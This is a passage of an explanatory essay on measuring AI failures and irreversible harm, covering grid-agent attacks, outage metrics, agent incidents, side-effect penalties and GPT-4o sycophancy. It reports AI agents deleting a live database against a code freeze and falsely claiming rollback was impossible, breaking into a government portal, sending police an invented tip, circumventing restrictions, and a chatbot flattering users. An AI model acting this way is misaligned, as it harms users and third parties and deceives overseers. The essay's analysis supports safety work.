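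The researchers interfered in three ways with the measurements the agent received, but left the simulated grid itself alone. Random faults imitated broken sensors by replacing some readings with zero and distorting others. A calculated attack changed the readings by up to 10%, which the grid's error checks would probably miss, to make the agent's best action look worse. In a learned attack, a second AI was trained to choose when and how to mislead the agent.

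To measure the damage, Tjhay and colleagues ran the same episode with and without interference and took the area between the two reward curves. In simplified form,

area = Σ (reward without interference − reward with interference)

with the sum running over the time steps. This is accumulated loss with an unusually good baseline. Hurricane researchers have to estimate theirs, whereas a simulator can run the same month again without the attack. One drawback is that the differences can cancel out. The agent sometimes scored higher with interference than without, as it tried to make up lost ground, and those steps reduce the area.

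The degradation time runs from the start of the interference to the lowest reward, and the restoration time runs from there to the highest reward that follows. In one example, the reward fell for about 190 steps (roughly 16 hours) and then rose for about 110 (roughly 9 hours). Because the highest later reward can still be below the normal level, an agent that never fully recovers also gets a finite restoration time. Judging how far the agent recovered therefore requires knowing that later reward as well.

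The results suggest that average recovery metrics can miss a grid collapse, a problem the paper doesn't spell out. Under random faults and the calculated attack, the agent usually kept the grid running for more than 90% as long as it did without interference. The learned attack reduced this to below 30%, so the simulated grid typically collapsed early. Yet the average recovery measures barely reflected the difference. Degradation times were between 424 and 480 steps for every kind of interference, and the learned attack had the shortest. It also caused the fewest dips per 1,000 steps, and its area per 1,000 steps was 109, against 146 for one of the settings with random faults. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the hours without power never enter the calculation, and dividing by the number of steps survived removes what remains of the difference. The difference does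 appear in total reward and survival time, which Tjhay and colleagues classify as measures of robustness.

A good reward doesn't guarantee that the grid is back in its earlier state, because the agent may have rearranged the connections and be coping with the new layout. The researchers therefore also compared the grid's actual state with and without interference. They wrote each state as a list of numbers, s and s′, and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

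similarity = Σ sᵢ s′ᵢ ÷ (√Σ sᵢ² × √Σ s′ᵢ²)

Identical states have a similarity of 1. In one episode with the learned attack, the similarity dropped sharply and returned to 1 within about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. After a smaller drop later in the episode, it took about 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours, to recover. The size of a disturbance therefore did not reliably predict how long it lasted. Averaged over all episodes with the learned attack, the grid's state took 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to recover, twice as long as the reward. For about half of that time, the agent's score could look healthy while the grid was still in an unfamiliar condition. With the other kinds of interference, the state recovered about as fast as the reward or faster.

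The check can miss a change in total load because cosine similarity ignores overall size. If every number in the list doubled, the score would still be 1, though a real grid with twice the load on every line would be in serious trouble. Tjhay and colleagues mention that other distance measures would also work, and ordinary (Euclidean) distance would detect the doubling.

There is some agreement about which indicators to use for real infrastructure. In *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures*, Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues (2025) collected indicators from the literature and had 12 experts help rank them for infrastructure that relies on AI. The top group contained the probability of a risk, the system's ability to supply its own energy, the loss of function, the recovery time and the minimum performance after a disturbance. The last three come from the resilience curve.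 But the experts scored each indicator on its cost, ease of automation, data needs, manageability and comprehensiveness. None of these criteria measures how much of the harm to people an indicator captures, so the ranking is better evidence of what is practical to measure than of what matters most.

An easily calculated indicator can also be misleading. In *RESMETRIC*, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) present a software tool that computes many resilience measures from one performance record, including a score for whether a system handles each disruption better than the last. They tested it on four machine-learning systems that identify gases in pipes. The only system that never updated itself scored highest for improvement, although its accuracy was always below their 80% threshold.

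### Why average recovery times mislead

Companies that run online services usually follow their progress with the mean time to recovery, the average recovery time over all incidents in a quarter or a year. If this number falls, managers conclude that their engineers are getting better at repairs. In 2021 the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, argued that the number is poorly suited to this purpose. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.)

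Davidovič tested whether the average would reveal an improvement that he had created artificially. As the incident analyst Courtney Nash (2022) explains in *Rethinking Reliability*, he split records of real incidents into two halves and shortened the incidents in one half, as if the company had bought a product that speeds up every repair. He then compared the two averages and repeated the process many times. The data included incidents from three companies. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists 798, 350 and 2,186 records for these companies, of which 173, 103 and 609 date from 2019.

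Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. About a third of the time, the average recovery time rose even though the incidents in that half had become shorter. At other times, it fell by far more than the true improvement.

This happens because most incidents end quickly but a few last for days, and those few dominate the average. Nash mentions one that lasted 116 hours because a company was updating some logs, though nobody was worried about it. If a company has nine one-hour incidents and one 116-hour incident, its mean recovery time is 12.5 hours. Whichever half of the data happens to contain the longest incidents will look worse, regardless of what the engineers did.

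Some invented figures show how large the effect is. Suppose recovery takes 100 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 200 minutes, which is plausible for data with such a long tail. A new tool then makes every recovery 10% faster, so the true average falls to 90 minutes and the standard deviation to 180. A company with 173 incidents a year, like the first of Davidovič's three in 2019, would have about 86 in each half. The random error in the difference between the two averages is

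√(200² ÷ 86 + 180² ÷ 86) ≈ 29 minutes

The real improvement is 10 minutes, about a third of the random error. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, recovery will appear to have slowed about 37% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the company would need nearly 2,000 incidents in each half, or about 11 years of outages before the change and 11 years after it. That is too long to wait, and the company's systems would have changed greatly by then.

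Mean recovery time can also rise when engineers prevent incidents. If a company has eight incidents of ten minutes and two of five hours, the mean is 68 minutes. If its engineers prevent all eight short ones, the mean rises to 300 minutes. In the talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, Laura de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn of "perverse incentives" from both mean recovery times and raw incident counts.

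A median is less sensitive to extreme cases, but Nash does not think it solves the problem. She also found almost no relation between an incident's duration and its severity. This is a more serious problem for recovery time than the noise, because more data would reduce the noise but would not make duration a measure of harm.

For some situations, Davidovič proposes replacements, such as measuring the step that changed instead of the whole incident. The Chief I/O's *How to Analyze Incidents Better with the Right Metrics* quotes him as writing that including the other steps "makes your ability to understand the impact of the change worse". OpenAI could, for example, time how long its engineers take to reconnect a server with and without the emergency tool it lacked during its June 2025 outage. After that outage, it planned regular recovery drills, which can supply these timings without another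 outage.

Nash suggests setting targets based on what customers experience and recording how many people and teams each incident tied up. She also recommends studying near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In her example, an engineer at the software company GitLab noticed that one server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The team discovered that a security certificate had expired and that somebody had lost the key needed to renew it. Everything was still running only because existing connections had stayed open, and any interruption would have made servers across the company refuse new ones. The incident has no recovery time because nothing went down, but GitLab learned more about its weaknesses from it than it would have from a quick repair.

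GitLab now combines the average with thresholds. According to *Incident Metrics*, a page in GitLab's staff handbook, the company wants to contain more than 80% of its most serious incidents within 30 minutes and to bring the number that last over an hour towards zero. Such a share is much steadier than an average because an incident of 116 hours counts as only one miss, but its weakness is that an incident of 31 minutes counts the same. GitLab starts the clock when customers first feel the effect, so slow discovery rightly makes the result worse. Its figures include only incidents with a recorded time of resolution, which is harmless for outages because they all end eventually. If another organisation applied the same rule to harm in general, its statistics would leave out anything permanent.

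### When an outage stops being reversible

A failed request to ChatGPT is usually a nuisance, but the same failure can kill someone if a hospital depends on the answer. The provider's curve would look the same in both cases. Suppose a hospital uses an AI service to pick out the most urgent scans, and its staff can do the sorting by hand for six hours before dangerous delays build up. Over a few years, the service has nine one-hour outages and one 15-hour outage. The mean is 2.4 hours, well below the six-hour limit, but patients may die during the long outage. Bruneau and Reinhorn distinguished such deaths, which result from lost health care capacity, from those an earthquake causes immediately.

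The useful figure for the hospital is therefore the share of outages that last longer than the six hours it can tolerate. The long outages that make an average unreliable are the ones that matter most to it. If the hospital lets go most of the staff who sorted scans, and the rest can manage for only half an hour, its tolerance falls to half an hour and all ten outages become dangerous, even though the service is as reliable as before.

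In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe with concern how AI is becoming essential to American infrastructure, including running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. A model failure at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, but the failure of an AI control system at a utility may cut off power and water. They expect AI to gradually replace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in during a failure or reverse course later. The people who stay may also lose the skill to take over. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "serious and irreversible disruption" for the worst failures of critical infrastructure.

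Pendleton and colleagues also worry about a slower kind of irreversibility that doesn't require an outage. A utility that has just adopted an AI system can still return to its old procedures, but once it has rebuilt its operations around the system, going back may be too expensive to consider. This is a lost option in Sunstein's sense. Pendleton and colleagues compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They want safeguards now, while changing course is still affordable. Their argument is a forecast, and AI may improve some utilities' reliability by more than it weakens their fallback. A utility's outage record can't settle the question, because it would look excellent until the first failure that staff couldn't handle manually.

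Failures can also spread between systems. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that a small AI failure may spread far beyond its origin, most likely through electricity and communications networks. OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 was a mild case. It began with maintenance at an infrastructure provider. After service had started to recover, the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks blocked legitimate traffic and caused a second wave of errors. Data centres also need electricity and water, so a grid operator who relied on AI to restore power after a blackout might find the AI unavailable until power returned.

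Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI act alone on tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow, if other safeguards protect the equipment. They would require human approval before an AI restores service or reconfigures a network, because a mistake there can do major harm. Human approval only helps if the people giving it could do the job themselves. A utility can test this by switching its AI off for a planned exercise and timing how long the staff cope. If they managed twelve hours one year and five the next, the utility would have lost seven hours of safety margin, even if its outage statistics had not changed.

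## AI agents that delete data or act on outside systems

An outage stops a service but usually leaves its stored data intact. An AI agent with permission to change a company's systems can also delete that data, and an agent with internet access can affect people who have never used it, for example by sending them messages. Backups can reverse most deletions, but they can't undo the effects of a message that someone has already read.

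### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI coding agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's entire live database, even though Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing. The database held contact details for business executives, according to an interview-based article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent's admission of "a catastrophic error in judgment".

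The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 18 July, in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The agent's claim also contradicted Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack pointed out, describes rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint that also reverts "any database changes".

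Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reported that Replit had confirmed that it had been restored from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". Both may describe the same rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups, and he offered Lemkin a refund.

The false claim about rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started again with an empty database, and Replit might eventually have discarded the old checkpoints.

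### Recovery point

Engineers who plan for data loss use two figures. One is recovery time. The other is the recovery point, the moment of the most recent usable copy. Anything written between that moment and the deletion is missing after the restoration:

lost work = time of deletion − time of last usable copy

Suppose a company copies its database every midnight, an agent deletes the database at 5 PM, and staff restore the copy by 6 PM. The recovery time is one hour, but the company has lost 17 hours of entries. A resilience curve that tracks whether the app works is back at 100% by 6 PM and does not show the missing entries. Some of them may be easy to replace, such as orders that customers also sent by email, but readings from a sensor that kept no copy are permanently lost. A deletion at a random time loses an average of 12 hours of entries if backups are daily, and seven and a half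 minutes if they run every 15 minutes.

A rollback also discards good changes made after the checkpoint. Someone who notices a deletion within minutes loses very little by rolling back, but after a week they have to choose between recovering the deleted records and keeping the week's new ones, or pay an engineer to merge the two.

Data loss can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices a deletion for 40, none of the remaining backups contain the deleted records. The loss can also be permanent if the agent can delete the backups. Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly, and the checkpoints survived. Masad responded to the incident by automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improving rollback, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

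The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises reports from multiple developers in July 2026 that the model had deleted critical files and entire working databases without permission. The entry describes the data loss as "significant", which suggests that some developers had no recent copy. But "data loss" can include files that somebody later restored, so it isn't clear how much of the harm was permanent. Incident records would be more useful if they gave the age of the last usable copy and the share of the data that was recovered.

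### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. At around 4 to 5 AM Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

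OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

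The portal presumably kept serving its other users normally, in which case its availability curve would have stayed at 100% throughout. The breach is easier to describe with four separate measurements: how long it took to stop the harm, detect it, disclose it to the victim and repair the weakness.

As far as anyone knows, the intrusion ended that morning. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. OpenAI disclosed it after another 29 days, at 2:42 AM on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia uses for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. Repairs were under way by 14 September, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability the next day.

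Services Australia's staff confirmed the problem four days after reading the email and 88 days after the breach. Better monitoring would shorten the first 54 days, a deadline for notifying victims would shorten the next 29, and a phone call might have saved the 36 hours. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timeliness and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. The government has accepted all of the review's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but they do not in themselves create a duty to report.

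Slow disclosure also left the portal exposed to other attackers who found the same weakness. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for this breach and for unauthorised access to other Australian government websites. Services Australia can fix the flaw in its server, but it cannot undo the exposure of the data. Even if OpenAI deleted its copies, Services Australia would have to take the company's word that none remained. The stakes appear to have been low in this case, but if the agent had taken patients' records, even a perfect repair of the server would not have helped those patients.

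### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model had to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described the murder and contained a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

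The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police response, mentioning "real victims, grieving families and investigators". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic grouped the tip with other cases and described their real-world impact as minimal.

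The false tip was therefore a near miss. A detective who took it seriously might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or told the victim's family about a new lead. A correction 81 days later would have ended the search but not recovered the detective's time or spared the family the disappointment. The spam filter prevented this by chance, since nobody had set it up to contain Anthropic's test.

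| Clock | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action ends | 19 June, as far as anyone knows | 18 July, when the model sent the form |
| Developer detects it | By 12 August (54 days) | By 7 October (81 days) |
| Developer tells the victim | 10 September (83 days) | 7 October (81 days) |
| Victim repairs the damage | Under way by 14 September (87 days) | Nothing to repair |

The Philadelphia police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to report it. Most of the delay was in detection if Anthropic found the tip in early October, and in reporting if it found the tip in July.

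Records of detection delays also leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August in transcripts that the search had missed. That case dated from January, so any average calculated before August left out a detection delay of at least six months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

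An incident can spread even when it is stopped quickly. In one of the July cases, a harmful software package was online for only about an hour but had already run on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

### Scoring an action in advance

All four metrics measure time that passes after the agent has acted. For irreversible actions, a metric that applies before the agent acts would be more useful.

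The simplest candidate is the share of an agent's actions that somebody could undo. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, of which 998 are edits to files with a full version history and two are emails. The share is 99.8% whether the emails went to two colleagues or to 50,000 customers. It mostly reflects the routine edits, much as a count of incidents mostly reflects short outages.

A second measure, reach, corrects for this by counting the people or systems that an irreversible action affects. In the example, reach is either 2 or 50,000. The developer of a published software package can only estimate reach, because anyone might download it. The false tip had a reach of one police department but could have had serious consequences for one family, so reach should be reported with a description of the possible harm.

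The third measure is the share of irreversible steps that require a person's approval. A written instruction alone is weak evidence that a step requires approval. The Replit agent ignored Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code. Replit's later separation of test and live databases is a stronger safeguard because it works even if the agent ignores instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Philadelphia test, Anthropic's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not ordinary forms. A list of forbidden actions will usually have gaps like this. Requiring approval for any message to an outsider would have covered the tip form, but it would have made the automated test much slower.

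### Relative reachability

Researchers had worked on the underlying problem for years before language-model agents could browse the web. A designer who rewards an agent for a task can't list everything the agent should leave alone on the way. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a general penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Their idea was to penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. In simplified form,

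penalty = (1 ÷ n) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, b is the baseline state it is compared with, and the sum runs over all n possible states x. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, shrinks with each step in the route, and is 0 if there is no route. The agent tries to maximise its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how cautious it should be.

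For example, suppose a database has three possible states (original, edited and empty), the baseline is the original, an edit or a deletion takes one step, and each step multiplies R by 0.99. If the agent empties the database and there is no backup, it can no longer reach the original (a loss of 1) or the edited version (a loss of 0.99), so the penalty is 1.99 ÷ 3, or about 0.66. If a backup exists and restoring it takes ten steps, the original has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the edited version about 0.895, so the penalty falls to about 0.06. With β set at 2, an agent that earns 1 point for freeing up disk space would score −0.33 for deleting without a backup and 0.87 for deleting with one, so it would delete the data only if a backup existed.

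Relative reachability includes something like recovery time, because slower restoration increases the penalty. Unlike a resilience curve, it can be calculated before anything goes wrong, and it counts an irreversible change as a definite loss instead of an undefined recovery time.

The choice of baseline matters here as much as it did for deaths after Hurricane Maria. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state has a reason to stop the person. That reason disappears if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted. But under that baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have fallen without its help. The researchers therefore proposed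 a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back incurs a penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Instead of asking which states an agent can still reach, they give it a set of extra goals and ask how well it could still pursue them. It never has to achieve these goals. They serve only to measure how much an action changes what the agent could do:

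penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the score it could expect if it did nothing for one step first. The researchers divide the penalty by the sum of the scores for doing nothing, so that its size doesn't depend on the units of the scores.

Suppose an agent could expect scores of 10, 8 and 6 on three extra goals, and the second requires a certain database. Deleting the database reduces the 8 to 0, so the penalty is 8 ÷ 24, or about 0.33. If the agent instead gains administrator rights on a server, which raises the third score from 6 to 14, the penalty is also about 0.33, because the formula uses the absolute value of each change, whether it is a gain or a loss.

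That is the main practical difference from relative reachability, which counts only losses. In the Medicare breach, the agent deleted nothing, so a penalty for lost states of the server would have been close to zero. But the agent had gained control, and attainable utility preservation could have penalised this if access to the server had helped with one of the extra goals. Relative reachability would register the breach only if the designer also included who has seen the data in the state of the world, because the agent could then never return to a state in which no outsider had seen the file.

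Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated extra goals kept an agent in small simulated grid worlds from side effects such as trapping a box in a corner or disabling its own off switch. This is encouraging because it suggests that designers don't need to know in advance what people value. But a grid world has only a few dozen squares and a handful of objects, so a random goal is likely to involve most of them. On the internet, a random goal would rarely involve the particular thing an agent affects, such as a Philadelphia tip form.

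### Tests of language-model agents

Developers now directly test whether their agents destroy things, usually without calculating either penalty. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, describes a test of whether the agent avoids destructive actions and preserves the user's changes. In training, a second model played a user who edited the same project while the agent worked, and the agent was rewarded for not reverting those edits. The new model scored 0.75 out of 1 on the test, up from 0.66 for the earlier GPT-5-Codex. That is still far below what a company would want before giving an agent access to data that it has not backed up.

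In 2026, Anthropic reported larger gains for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises the results. In one test, total failures fell from 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. A second test used situations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Researchers prefilled the model's output, writing the beginning and letting the model continue. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of these cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

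The gap between 0.8% and 18% or more shows how strongly the result depends on the test. Prefilling is artificial, so the higher rates do not estimate how often the model destroys things in ordinary use. They may indicate what it does when a task has already started to go wrong, which is when a company most needs it to stop. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. That could still mean almost 1,000 cases in every ten million outputs, and the percentage does not separate reversible cases from irreversible ones.

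If a failure rate counts a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database as one failure each, a model can improve its score by avoiding only harmless deletions. A test could avoid this by recording, for each failure, whether a copy existed, how long restoration took and how many outsiders the action affected. Researchers can easily record these details in a simulation because, like Tjhay and colleagues with their power grid, they can run the same episode with and without the agent's action.

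### Context the agent cannot see

These measures depend on someone knowing what an action will do, and the agent often doesn't. In the database example, one command had a penalty of 0.06 or 0.66 depending on whether a backup existed, which may be recorded only in a system the agent can't access. The Replit agent overestimated the damage when it declared a recoverable database lost. An agent can also underestimate the damage. In an essay on repairing the damage from AI errors, Vanlightly describes how Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed a user's files that same month. According to the user, Anurag Gupta, the agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and moved the files into the folder anyway, so each file overwrote the one before. Moving a file is normally easy to reverse, and it was irreversible here only because the folder didn't exist.

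Sometimes the agent's user can't see the relevant context either. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The gym's staff could probably have put the customer back if they had known, but if the class took place before they did, the customer's loss may have been permanent.

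Krakovna and colleagues recognised that no agent could calculate the reachability of every state in a realistic world, so they proposed approximations. In their experiments, the agent estimated reachability from the changes it had already encountered. Turner and colleagues' agent also learned by practice how well it could pursue its extra goals. Both methods are reasonable in a simulator, where an agent can break the same vase thousands of times, but they are much less useful to an agent that deals with an unfamiliar company's database once and cannot practise on it.

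In OpenAI's training with a simulated user, the agent learns to leave alone any change it did not make, so it does not have to work out why somebody changed a file or whether the old version still exists. The equivalent rule for actions would be to treat each one as irreversible until somebody has tested a way to undo it. This rule would cause false alarms, and a reviewer who receives 200 approval requests a day, 199 of them harmless, will probably stop reading them carefully.

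A company can reduce the number of requests by changing the system instead of the agent. If every deleted file goes to a holding area for 30 days and the agent cannot empty it, deletions can be reversed during that time regardless of the agent's judgment. The nearest equivalent for messages to outsiders is a delay before sending, which gives someone time to cancel but doesn't help once the message has been sent. After the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic took the stricter precaution of turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

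## Chatbots and psychological harm after the 2025 GPT-4o rollback

A chatbot can influence what its users believe and do, even if it has no tools for actions such as deleting a database or sending a form to the police. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within a week. A resilience curve for this incident shows only which version people were using, so it shows a short incident with a full recovery even if the effects on users lasted longer.

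### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update, which combined several changes. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

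Automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

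| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Users on the earlier version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update | Falling from 100% |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release | 0% |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it | 0% |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback | Rising |
| Tuesday 29 April | Completed the rollback for free users, with paid users to follow | At or near 100% |

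The last row comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The detection delay was about three days and the recovery time about five, both measured from the start of the release.

OpenAI did not publish a daily measure of how sycophantic the answers were, so the table uses the share of users on the earlier version as the vertical axis. If the release and the rollback each took one day at a steady pace, and everyone had the update for the three days in between, the accumulated loss is 50 + 300 + 50 = 400 percent-days, 40 to 65 times the loss from ChatGPT's outage that June. If the axis shows availability instead, the loss is presumably zero, because ChatGPT kept answering. A curve of user approval might even have risen, as it did in the trial before launch.

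None of these axes measures harm. Most users probably lost little from a few days of flattery. But ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin. If one in 100,000 of them (an invented rate) made a serious decision, such as stopping a medication, because of a flattering answer, that would be 5,000 people. The curve would show them as recovered on 29 April, the same as every other user.

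The baseline excludes anyone whom earlier versions of GPT-4o may have harmed. The curve starts at 100% on 24 April, as if the previous version were harmless. ChatGPT had offered versions of GPT-4o since May 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while". The rollback returned every user to one of those earlier versions.

### Deaths and lawsuits

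The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern GPT-4o or ChatGPT in general, not the April update. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

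The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The claim that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths therefore remains an allegation.

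Some of the alleged harm came well after the rollback. In August 2025, a former tech worker killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports a claim that the chatbot had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop the suit, but that doesn't establish that the claim is true. A 15-year-old boy in Lebanon died by suicide in April 2026, a year after the rollback. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

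Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents the boy's family, also filed suits for two people who say months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic. It describes both as recovering but with "significant scars that may never heal". If the scars never heal, part of their loss is permanent too, though a count of deaths would not include it.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide.

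The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the harm. Courts may reject some of the claims, and other families may never learn what a relative discussed with a chatbot, which leaves them little reason to connect a death with ChatGPT. The San Francisco Focal reports that the boy's family went three months without information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices.

### How many users show signs of distress

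OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of distress in their conversations. The last column of the table converts these percentages into numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
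| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Adding the rows together would count some people twice, since one user can show several signs. OpenAI counted the 560,000 users for showing signs of an emergency, whatever they wanted from the conversation. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* misdescribes them as people who turn to ChatGPT for help with their mental health.

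OpenAI warns that a system for detecting rare conditions has to tolerate some false alarms if it is to find a useful share of the real cases. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 0.06% of users really have signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches three quarters of them but wrongly flags 0.025% of everyone else. It reports

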